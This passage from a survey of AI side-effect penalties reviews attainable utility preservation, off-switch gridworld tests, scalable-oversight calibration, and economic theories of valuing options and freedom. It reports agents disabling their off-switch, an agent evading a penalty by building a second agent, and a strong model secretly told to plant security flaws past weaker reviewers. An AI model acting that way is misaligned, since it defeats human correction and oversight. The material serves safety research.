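| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
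| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The table doesn't show that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability. The relative reachability agent used the ordinary inaction baseline and counted only losses, and AUP fails the same tests with those two settings. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with AUP's settings.

Turner and colleagues also varied the settings for the version without a model. In Options, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that if the values of different goals were unrelated, the agent would have needed an enormous number of goals before one happened to discourage pushing the crate into the corner. A low discount factor discouraged the agent from moving, because each auxiliary goal then depended mostly on the squares next to it. A low penalty weight brought the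 side effects back. They suggest that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this works where ordinary movements have large and unpredictable consequences, since a weight low enough to let the agent move may be too low to prevent damage.

### Learning the real goal later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, ask what an agent ought to do if somebody will tell it the real goal later. In their model, the agent knows only how likely each possible goal is, and on every step there is a probability $p$ that a person reveals the right one. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

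$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The first term is what the agent expects to earn in state $s$, averaged over the possible goals. The second is how well it could do from $s$ once it knew the goal. This is derived option value, as in the economists' models. The formula also provides a way to set the weight. A designer who expects to correct the agent after about 20 steps should use $p = 1/20$.

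AUP resembles this solution, but Turner and colleagues have not derived it from the model. One difference is that $R'$ rewards the agent for becoming more capable, whereas AUP penalizes it for that.

Turner and colleagues also tested whether AUP protects goals the agent has never seen. They revealed a new goal after ten steps and scored the agent on what it had already earned on that goal plus the most it could still earn. In Options, AUP beat an agent with no penalty on 78% of 1,000 random goals. In Damage, AUP made the agent avoid the person, but it beat the agent with no penalty on only 49% of random goals. The median difference there was about zero, although a few large wins made the average slightly positive. They don't know why the two worlds differ.

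AUP did far better than the unpenalized agent on the designers' intended goal, which was to finish without the side effect. As Turner and colleagues say, this is unsurprising, because they designed AUP to pass these tests. More notably, AUP lost very little on the exact opposite of that goal.

### Why penalize an agent for gaining options?

The 2022 model assumes that the correction arrives at a time the agent can't influence. A real agent might be able to prevent the correction, for example by disabling its off-switch.

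Suppose somebody is about to switch off the agent in the hall, and the agent can press a button that disables the switch. If it does nothing, it will be off by the next step and all three auxiliary goals will be worth 0. If it presses the button, each will be worth 0.9. A penalty that counts only losses would be 0, because no goal has become harder to achieve, but AUP also counts gains, so its penalty is 2.7. (The values for doing nothing are all 0 here, so the designer has to scale the penalty by something else, such as the penalty for some mild action.) AUP also discourages the agent from switching itself off when nobody else was going to, because that would reduce each of the three values from 0.9 to 0, which is again a penalty of 2.7.

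In the five-world table, penalizing only losses, rather than any change, alters AUP's result only in the off-switch test. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* found the same pattern in that test. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone, whether the penalty measured reachability or attainable utility. So the protection comes from penalizing gains as well as losses.

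The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. Every agent that Krakovna and her coauthors tested with this baseline left the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it unless the penalty weight was above 1. The weights may explain the difference, since Krakovna's group picked the best of eight values up to 300 and Turner's used 0.67. Results also depend on how a test represents shutdown. Krakovna and her coauthors note that the advantage of counting gains doesn't hold in another off-switch world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

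Even with gains included, the version of AUP that learns without a model failed, because $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ measures the value of doing nothing for only one step and then doing the best the agent can for goal $i$. If the goal needs the agent to stay on, doing its best includes disabling the switch one step later. In Turner and colleagues' example, an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. Disabling the switch immediately then incurs a penalty of only 1. Compared with being shut down, the difference would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The agent with a world model passes because it simulates doing nothing for several more steps, by which time it is still on if it disabled the switch and off if it didn't.

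Counting gains in the penalty can discourage an agent from preventing a loss. Suppose a fire will destroy rooms B and C unless the agent in the hall puts it out now. If the agent does nothing, only the goal for A keeps its value of 0.9. If it puts the fire out, all three goals are worth 0.9, so the penalty is 1.8. Starting such a fire in a safe building would also incur a penalty of 1.8. The penalty is then divided by a scale, which is 0.9 in the burning building and 2.7 in the safe one, so the scaled penalty is 2 for putting the fire out and only 0.67 for starting one. At the default weight of 0.67, putting the fire out incurs a weighted penalty of about 1.34, so an agent that earns 1 for doing so would let it burn.

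The penalty treats a gain the same way whether the agent got it by saving two rooms from a fire or by preventing itself from being switched off. Krakovna and her coauthors acknowledge that penalizing every change can obstruct desirable changes more than penalizing only losses does, and Lindner and colleagues object more generally that an agent's impact can be neutral or good. Nobody has a principled way to choose between the two forms, and Turner and colleagues call the choice "more of an art than a science". They also tried removing the absolute value, so that gains on some goals cancel losses on others, but this didn't change the agent's behavior in Options or Damage, so tests in those two worlds can't settle the question.

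Turner himself writes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that he has no approach that reliably stops agents from seeking power. For example, an agent might build a second agent whose abilities the penalty doesn't measure.

### From dozens of states to billions

The grid worlds have a few dozen states each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much harder test. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. Wainwright and Eckersley thought AUP needed more research before anyone could use it in such a large and changing world.

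Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli attempted this in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). The agents earned reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The side effect was damage to green cells, which the reward ignored. The researchers measured this damage by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked without the agent.

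Giving each state its own random reward is impractical when there are billions of states. Instead, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each image of the grid into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, although nobody had designed it to represent anything. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain, and the last 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

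The table compares AUP with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, trained without a penalty. The researchers trained each agent on sets of eight random levels and tested it on the same levels.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher than PPO |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher than PPO |
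| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced side effects in every task, although the researchers had tuned its settings only on the first. A much simpler method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, protected green cells better than AUP in the second and fourth tasks. It works well there because little changes in those levels unless the agent acts. But the agent with this penalty earned less reward than the AUP agent in all four tasks, and usually earned none when new cells appeared at random.

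The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings had just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28% in the table. Results varied with the randomly generated levels, which may explain the difference. Side effects tended to increase as the agents trained on more levels, but AUP caused fewer than PPO at every number of levels tested.

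Some results are hard to reconcile with the explanation for why AUP works. If random auxiliary goals protect the correct goal by covering many possibilities, using more of them should help, as it did in the grid worlds. In SafeLife, however, four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that one is enough because destroying a pattern lowers the value of almost any goal, but this doesn't explain why extra goals did harm. AUP's higher reward in two tasks is also odd, since the method adds a penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have happened to guide the agent towards its task during training. If so, part of AUP's success had little to do with preserving options.

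Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The SafeLife agents used the one-step comparison that had failed the off-switch test, and none of the four tasks included an off-switch. The experiment is evidence that AUP can limit damage in a large world, but it doesn't test whether an AUP agent would accept correction.

### Ranking the penalty below other rules

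Later work has kept the idea of the penalty but relied on it less. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts it to agents that can't observe the whole state. The penalty becomes the average change in what the agent expects each auxiliary goal to be worth, given its beliefs before and after an action.

This penalty is the fourth of five terms in the agent's reward. It ranks below waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, in that order, and above doing the task. Nayebi chooses the weights so that doing better at the task can never make up for breaking one of the rules above it. He proves that in a one-round game, the best policy is to wait for approval and leave the switch working. He extends the result to many rounds, with a bound on the probability of failure when the agent has learned the five terms imperfectly.

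These proofs don't show that AUP protects an off-switch, because the first two terms reward the desired behaviour directly and the penalty doesn't have to produce it. Nayebi also lists scaling up the AUP signal as an open problem. He considers it workable for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but not yet for agents that use tools for hours.

### Adjusting the penalty weight as the agent acts

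Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address two practical difficulties with AUP, which are learning a value function for every auxiliary goal and choosing $\lambda$. They replace the value functions with any functions $q_i$ that give an action a score. A score might come from a small language model that reviews what a larger one proposes to do. The penalty compares the scores for an action with those for a safe default action $a_0$:

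$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The agent chooses the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. It then finds out how much harm the action did, $\ell_t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average harm that the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.1, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one fully harmful action, so the rule keeps harm to about one action in twenty.

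Overman and Bayati prove that after $t+1$ actions, the average harm is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1 and the weight starts at 0, the bound in the example above is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000.

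The guarantee has three main conditions. The default action must be harmless, every other action must have a penalty above zero, and the agent must find out about harm after it acts. Overman and Bayati show that delayed or noisy reports of harm weaken the guarantee only slightly. They consider the method poorly suited to rare catastrophes because the guarantee covers only the average over a long run, not any single action.

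The proof holds whatever the scores measure and however poorly they distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. If they distinguish them poorly, the weight rises and the agent falls back on the default more often. Good scores make the agent more useful at the same level of harm. Because the penalty counts changes in both directions, it also penalizes an action that every reviewer considers better than the default, just as AUP penalizes putting out a fire.

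The largest test used 300 real software problems. A strong language model wrote three fixes for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model scored the fixes. The least thorough fix was the default.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Flawed fixes chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
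| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but it gave up much of the possible improvement in performance to do so. With a 5% target, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than the default did, out of a possible gain of 17 points. The researchers also planted the flaws themselves, so they could tell the agent immediately whenever it chose one. A company using the method would have to discover the flaws first.

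In two text adventure games with labels for unethical choices, the method kept the violation rate within about 3 percentage points of every target. In one game, with a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward. In the other, with a 10% target, they fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

Overman and Bayati compared their adjustable-weight method with fixed-weight AUP in a grid world where the agent could harm wildlife, which was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both agents used the same eight value functions, one for each species. When both harmed wildlife on about 22.5% of steps, the adjustable-weight agent earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-weight agent. In a sample winter run, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps at a time, while the adjustable-weight agent explored almost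 twice as many squares and did more harm. The designers had already decided that the wildlife mattered, so the auxiliary goals in this test weren't random.

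## Can an agent coherently want options for their own sake?

Reachability penalties and AUP put options directly into the reward, so an agent can lose reward for removing an option that nobody would ever have used. Economists have a simple argument against valuing options in this way. A person choosing from a set ends up with one option, so the set is worth only as much as its best option. In *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022) give the example of a customer who wants one particular model of camera. Every shop that stocks that model suits the customer equally well, however many other cameras the shop sells.

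Economists call a set of choices a menu. If $U(b)$ is the worth of item $b$, the value of menu $x$ is

$$V(x) = \max_{b \in x} U(b)$$

If the agent in the hall knows that the prize is in A, then A alone is worth 1, and so are A and B together and all three rooms together. Under this rule, two items together are never worth more than the better of the two alone. An agent that ranks A and B together above either one alone must have some other reason, such as being unsure which it will want.

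### Unsure of one's own tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers somebody who chooses a menu now and an item from it later, like a diner who books a restaurant months ahead. He assumes that they can rank all the menus consistently, and adds two axioms:

1. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu inside it. This is the preference for flexibility.
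2. If adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference once the menu has grown in other ways.

The second axiom rules out options that are valuable only in combination. If an agent that has A doesn't care about also having B, then it still shouldn't care about B once C is available too. The agent will enter only one room, so it is hard to see how C could make B more useful.

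Kreps proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if they were maximising

$$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in x} U(b, s)$$

Each $s$ is a taste the person might have later, and $U(b,s)$ is how much item $b$ is worth to someone with that taste. The person learns their taste before choosing from the menu, so they get the best item for whichever taste they have.

Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique compare two people, Alice and Bob. Suppose they are choosing among the rooms. Alice is sure that she prefers A to B and B to C. Bob may turn out to agree with her, or to prefer B to A and A to C. If a favourite room is worth 2, the next 1 and the last 0, Alice values A alone at 2 and gains nothing from having B as well. Adding the values under his two possible tastes, Bob values A alone at $2 + 1 = 3$, and A with B at $2 + 2 = 4$. Adding C leaves him at 4, because he wouldn't choose it under either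 taste. Bob's interest in options is derived, like the quasi-option value of a planner waiting for news, but the news he is waiting for is about his own tastes.

### Why choices don't reveal the motive

Kreps's formula also fits people who simply like having choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider somebody who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one, whatever is on it. This person satisfies Kreps's axioms, so some set of possible tastes must account for their choices. In fact, more than one does. Here are two explanations for an agent that ranks menus of rooms by length:

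| Possible taste | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation: wants only A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First explanation: wants only B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First explanation: wants only C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second explanation: A, then C, then B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second explanation: B, then A, then C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second explanation: C, then B, then A | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Kreps's formula gives 1 for any single room, 2 for any pair and 3 for all three under the first explanation, and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. Both explanations rank menus only by how many rooms they contain. Three different agents would therefore choose the same menus: one that expects to want one particular room, one that expects to have a full ranking of the rooms, and one that likes open doors for their own sake.

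Dekel and colleagues narrow down the possible tastes by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose the agent can choose A for certain or a coin toss between B and C, and somebody adds a coin toss between A and B. Under the first explanation, the menu is still worth 2. Under the second, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because an agent that likes B best and C least would choose the new lottery. Dekel and colleagues prove that if each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility, only one set of tastes is consistent with the agent's choices, apart from trivial differences. Their main condition is that letting the agent toss a coin between items already on the menu doesn't change the menu's value.

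This condition excludes an agent that counts every lottery as another option, since such an agent would gain endless options from coins with different odds. It doesn't exclude every agent with options as a terminal goal. Suppose an agent adds up its best chance of getting into each room:

$$V(x) = \sum_i \max_{\ell \in x} \Pr(\text{room } i \mid \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is a lottery on the menu. This is total reachability without discounting, and an agent could value it for its own sake. But Kreps's formula gives exactly the same thing under the first explanation, so no choice between menus could show which motive the agent has. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* uses this overlap to present a single theorem that describes either someone who is unsure what they will want or someone who values several aspects of freedom.

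Even if we know the agent is unsure of its tastes, we may not be able to tell from its choices how likely it thinks each taste is. For example, a one-in-ten chance of finding C worth 10 adds as much to a menu's value as a certainty of finding it worth 1. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, separates beliefs from tastes by letting the ranking of menus depend on circumstances that an observer can also see.

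If the agent wants all three doors open only because it doesn't know where the prize is, it should stop giving anything up to keep B and C open once it is told that the prize is behind A. If it continues, it might value the options themselves, or it might just like being in the hall. These motives are hard to distinguish while the rules of the environment stay fixed, because a reward for open doors is then equivalent to a fixed reward for each state, with a high reward for the hall. We could tell them apart by sealing the doors: an agent that values options would lose interest in the hall, while one that likes the hall would stay.

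### Could somebody exploit such an agent?

Philosophers and economists often test preferences for coherence by looking for a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts but that leave it where it started with less money. Suppose the agent knows that the prize is in A, but the door to A won't open for another ten steps. Somebody offers to keep the doors to B and C open in the meantime for 0.08 a step. An ordinary reward maximiser refuses. An agent that gains 0.05 a step from each of these open doors accepts, pays 0.80, and then walks into A.

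The agent has paid for options that it knew it would never use, but this isn't a money pump, because in return it got ten steps with two extra doors open, which were worth 1.00 to it before discounting. The axioms of expected utility require an agent to rank outcomes and gambles consistently, but they don't restrict what an outcome may include. An outcome can be a whole history, including the doors that were open at each step as well as the rooms the agent entered. An agent that maximises the expected total of its task reward and a bonus for options therefore satisfies the axioms. The can-collecting robot that waited forever with a full battery was coherent in this sense, although its designer had given it the wrong reward.

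Some ways of valuing options do allow a money pump. Imagine an agent that takes the larger of two menus if their best rooms differ in value by no more than 0.1, and otherwise takes the menu with the better best room. We offer it three menus:

- one room worth 1
- two rooms worth 0.9 each
- three rooms worth 0.8 each

The agent will swap the first menu for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first, and we can charge a small fee each time. It could avoid this by combining quality and number in a single score. If it adds 0.15 per room to the value of the best room, the menus score 1.15, 1.20 and 1.25, so it swaps twice and then stops. The first agent is exploitable because it trades options against results inconsistently.

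However, this kind of coherence is a weak test. If histories can include anything, every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to histories in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others. Even the agent that keeps swapping menus would pass if we supposed that it enjoyed swapping. The agent that paid 0.80 looks plainly irrational if only the rooms an agent enters count as outcomes, because it then gets the same result as an agent that paid nothing. But counting outcomes that way assumes that unused options have no value of their own, which is the point in dispute. Wanting options for their own sake is thus unusual and expensive, but it is coherent as long as the agent weighs options consistently against everything else.

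### The case for valuing freedom itself

Wanting options for their own sake may not be so unusual among people. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) illustrates the economist Amartya Sen's view with a graduate called Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering. By the best-member rule, which values a set of options only by its best option, Jill is as well off if engineering is the only job open to her as if she chooses it from a wide range of good careers. Sen disagrees, because he thinks a life should be judged partly by the real opportunities a person has.

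John Stuart Mill thought that making choices develops judgement and self-control, and Robert Nozick connected choice with leading an autonomous and meaningful life. Ian Carter measures freedom by the quantity of action available to a person, and argues that freedom has value beyond that of the particular things one is free to do. Not all of these arguments support wanting options as a terminal goal. Mill valued choice partly because practice at choosing improves the chooser, so his argument would apply to an artificial agent only if choosing improved it in a similar way.

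*Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary people share Sen's view. In a survey about choosing hospitals, the researchers showed 4,902 people in ten countries 15 pairs of menus. For each pair, participants said which menu offered more freedom, which item was best, and which menu was better overall. More than 80% of participants preferred the menu with more freedom at least once when, by their own account, its best item was no better than the other menu's. Participants did this in 48% of the cases where it was possible.

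The 48% is better evidence than the 80%, since a participant with several opportunities might do it once by mistake. Ferreira and colleagues checked for mistakes and for uncertainty about future tastes, and concluded that neither explained their main results. But participants were answering survey questions and gave up nothing to get a longer menu, so the study doesn't show how much they value freedom.

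### Do simple axioms reduce freedom to counting?

If options are valuable in themselves, we need a way to say which menu offers more of that value. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

1. All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, because none offers a choice.
2. Adding the same new item to two menus, or removing the same item from both, doesn't change which offers more freedom.
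3. Two items offer more freedom than either of them alone.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders menus by their number of items. In the hall example, room A alone offers as much freedom as room B alone, by the first axiom. By the second, they still offer equal freedom when C is added to each, and the same reasoning makes all pairs equal. By the third, A and B together offer more than A alone, so any pair offers more than any single room. Repeating this with more rooms extends the result to menus of any size.

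Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this rule "naive". It ranks a menu with only a rotten apple equal to one with only a good apple. It also counts a traveller who can choose between a red car and a blue car as being as free as one who can choose between a car and a train. Ferreira and colleagues found that most participants nevertheless judged freedom by some form of counting. When participants judged which menu was better overall, rules based on the quality of the items fitted their answers best, although people differed widely.

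Foster traces the result to the first axiom, which says that all single-item menus are equal. He weakens the third axiom so that a second item need not increase freedom, and drops the part of the second about removing items. The only rankings left still count items, up to some limit, and ignore the rest. With a limit of two, for instance, a second item adds freedom but a third adds none. Quality can count only if the first axiom is dropped. Each item could then have its own weight, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

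The same problem arises for artificial agents. In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks states by Pattanaik and Xu's rule, and relative reachability with equal weights also ignores what each reachable state is like.

Foster's alternative, effective freedom, brings back uncertainty about tastes. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best item is at least as good under every taste the person might have. His example is Kamala, who watches Bollywood films sometimes for the dancing and sometimes for the fights. A choice between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting suits her better in either mood than a choice between two films in the middle. Counting options would rank the two pairs equally. Effective freedom also needs no probabilities, but it often can't rank two menus, for example when each is better under a different taste.

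An agent can end up counting options because it doesn't know its own tastes. Foster notes that Kenneth Arrow's version, which assigns a probability to each taste, can reduce to counting when every possible ranking of the items is equally likely. If each of the six rankings of A, B and C is equally likely and the rooms are worth 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference, a single room has an expected value of 1, a pair 1.67 and all three 2. An agent that knew nothing about its future tastes would therefore rank menus by length without valuing length for its own sake. If it learned that it was unlikely to want C, it would stop counting C equally with A and B.

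### Reasons to want fewer options

A rational agent can violate Kreps's first axiom, because extra options can do harm. In Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's model, options can tempt people. A dieter who wants the healthy snack may prefer a menu without the sweet one, even if they expect to resist it, because resisting takes effort. Dekel and colleagues allow for this by letting some tastes count against a menu. Suppose the dieter's considered taste gives the healthy snack 2 and anything else 0, while a craving for sweets gives the sweet snack 1 and anything else 0. The menu's value is its highest score under the considered taste minus its highest score under the craving. The healthy snack alone is worth $2 - 0 = 2$, and the menu with both snacks is worth $2 - 1 = 1$.

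Gul and Pesendorfer assume that combining two menus always produces a menu that ranks between them. Dekel and colleagues point out that this fails if a person has more than one craving. If the dieter also craves salty snacks, a menu with the healthy snack and either temptation is worth 1, but a menu with all three is worth 0, less than either of the menus it combines.

Laboratory experiments suggest that preferences for fewer options are common. In an experiment by Toussaert, which Ferreira and colleagues cite, more than a quarter of participants preferred to remove tempting options. In another, people valued a menu less than their favourite item on it, perhaps because they feared choosing badly. An artificial agent might have no cravings, but it could still have other reasons to want fewer options. Comparing more options can take more computation, and giving up an option can make a promise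 or threat credible.

### Auxiliary goals as possible tastes

Kreps's formula closely resembles the rewards that AI researchers use to protect an agent's options. Here is the sum from the future-task reward, written out so that the agent's choice of policy is visible:

$$\sum_i F(i) \max_\pi V_i^\pi(s)$$

Each possible task $i$ corresponds to a taste, the policies available from state $s$ form the menu, and $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$. In both formulas, the agent learns what it wants and then chooses the best option available. The comparison is an inference from the formulas. Turner and colleagues, who study a more general version of this sum, don't cite Kreps.

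If the comparison holds, very different sets of auxiliary goals can produce the same ranking of states, just as different tastes can explain the same choices between menus. Suppose one designer uses three equally likely goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for entering a particular room, and another designer gives each room a random reward between 0 and 1. The table shows the average value of the best available room.

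| Open rooms | One goal per room | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Both designers' agents prefer to have more rooms open, but they differ in how much they would give up for them. Losing the third room reduces the value of the first agent's options by 0.33 and the second's by only 0.08. If both agents give options the same weight, the first would give up much more to keep that room open. The designers' choice of goals therefore matters even when it doesn't affect the ranking.

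AUP breaks Kreps's first axiom, that adding options never makes a menu worse, because it also penalises an agent for gaining options. Someone with a preference for flexibility would never mind being able to unlock a fourth room, but an AUP agent would incur a penalty for gaining that ability. Temptation also makes people avoid extra options, but a dieter dislikes particular items, whereas AUP penalises any increase in what the agent can achieve compared with doing nothing.

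### Waiting to learn the goal

An agent with a sum like this in its reward has options as a terminal goal, whatever the designer's reason for adding it. In Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's 2022 model, the agent has no terminal interest in options, but the sum appears when we work out how the agent should act.

This is the model from the discussion of AUP, in which a person reveals the true goal after a delay. It is an assistance game, meaning that the person knows the goal from the start and an AI assistant has to act without knowing it. In the general version, the news comes at a random time $t$, which need not be equally likely to arrive on every step. The assistant should then maximise

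$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s_t)\big]\right]$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the possible reward functions. As before, the first part covers the time when the assistant is still guessing, and the second its average ability to pursue the goal once it knows it. (POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of general ability, is a rescaled version of that average.)

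Turner and colleagues compare the assistant to an Uber driver who has no passenger yet and waits where they could quickly pick up any of several likely customers. The driver doesn't value being near many customers for its own sake, and stops caring about the others once one books a ride.

If every state has the same average reward, only the assistant's ability to pursue later goals matters. Only the average reward matters if the assistant could pursue those goals equally well from any state, or if the news will never come.

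In the hall, suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of the three rooms, and on each step there is a chance $p$ that the person names the right one. Waiting for the answer is then worth

$$\frac{0.9p}{0.1 + 0.9p}$$

A blind guess is worth $1/3$, so the assistant should wait if $p$ is above $1/18$, which means it expects an answer within 18 steps on average. When the light took a fixed time to come on, waiting was worthwhile only up to ten steps. A longer average delay is worthwhile here because the answer might come early, when discounting has reduced its value only slightly. If $p$ is below $1/18$, the assistant guesses and lets the other doors lock. An agent that values open doors for their own sake values them just as much when an answer becomes unlikely or has already arrived.

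Turner and colleagues also rewrite their solution to look more like AUP. The assistant earns the average reward and loses

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

times the amount by which its average ability falls short of what it would have been under some fixed policy, such as doing nothing. In the earlier example, where $p$ is $1/20$, the weight is $1/19$. If the answer has an even chance of coming on each step, the weight is 1. A terminal goal of keeping options open gives no such reason for choosing one weight over another.

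The designer must specify the probability of each possible goal, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard. If the designer gives C no chance of being the right room, the assistant will treat C as Bob does and let its door lock even when it gains nothing in return. Turner and colleagues suspect that existing side-effect penalties work reasonably well over a wide range of probabilities, but they haven't proved this.

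### When nobody can list the goals

Kreps later suggested that his formula could describe people who can't foresee everything that might happen. A planner who hasn't thought of a leak can still allow for the possibility that they will want to be on the near bank instead of the far one, without knowing why. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether such a planner has unforeseen contingencies, since the planner can foresee every way they might come to feel about the items.

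Larry Epstein and his coauthors objected that someone who knows their list of possibilities is incomplete may be unable to assign a single probability to each taste. *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) describes the alternative, in which a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each menu by the worst of them. If the agent thinks the chance of wanting A is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, A alone is worth only 0.2 to it, while all three rooms are still worth 1 because one of them will certainly be right. With a definite probability of one third, A alone would be worth 0.33. Distrusting its own probabilities therefore raises the value the agent places on the other two rooms from 0.67 to 0.80, but it still wants them only because it might use them.

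Chávez and Shachter likewise ask how good a choice would still be if the decision maker's beliefs changed. They measure how far it falls short of the best choice at each probability the decision maker might come to hold, then average these shortfalls, treating all the probabilities as equally likely. For example, an agent that is 95% sure the prize is in A expects 0.95 from entering now and 0.90 from waiting for a reliable light. But averaged over every probability from 0 to 1, entering falls short of the better choice by 0.405, and waiting by only 0.005. An agent that waits for this reason gives up 0.05 of expected value by its present beliefs, so if it really is 95% sure, it isn't maximising expected utility. If it doubts that figure, it should use a lower one in its ordinary expected-value calculation, which also favours waiting once the figure is below 90%.

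## When does an agent that values options hoard them or refuse to act?

An agent can value options coherently and still never do its job. Whether this happens depends on the size and timing of its reward for options. The designer could reward the agent at every step that options stay open, penalise it once for losing them, or base the reward on each change in them. These schemes can lead to very different behaviour even with the same measure of options and the same weight.

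### A bonus on every step

Suppose the agent in the hall knows that the prize of 1 is in A. Its designer adds a bonus of $b$ for each bit of empowerment that the agent has at the end of a step. The hall gives it 2 bits and a locked room gives it none. Entering A therefore earns 1 and nothing afterwards, while waiting forever earns

$$2b + 0.9 \times 2b + 0.9^2 \times 2b + \dots = \frac{2b}{1-0.9} = 20b$$

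Once $b$ exceeds 0.05, the agent never takes the prize. No weight makes it wait for a while and then go in. Waiting $k$ steps before entering is worth

$$20b + 0.9^k(1-20b)$$

so below 0.05 every step of waiting makes the total worse, and above 0.05 every step makes it better. A designer who raised the weight gradually would see an agent that entered at once, right up to the point where it stopped entering at all.

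At the threshold, the bonus is 0.1 per step, a tenth of the prize, but the agent collects the prize once and the bonus indefinitely. A more patient agent refuses the prize at even lower weights. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever is worth $200b$, so the agent refuses the prize at any weight above 0.005. If the prize instead gave a reward of 1 on every step spent in A, patience would increase both totals by the same factor, and the agent would enter A at any weight below 0.5.

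A deadline can turn refusal into delay. Suppose the agent knows that everything ends after ten steps, and $b$ is 0.1. Entering immediately is worth 1, never entering is worth 1.30, and entering on the tenth step is worth 1.61. The agent therefore waits until the last step, when the discounted prize is worth 0.39 instead of 1. It does the same for any $b$ between 0.05 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it never enters, because even the final step's bonus is worth more than the prize.

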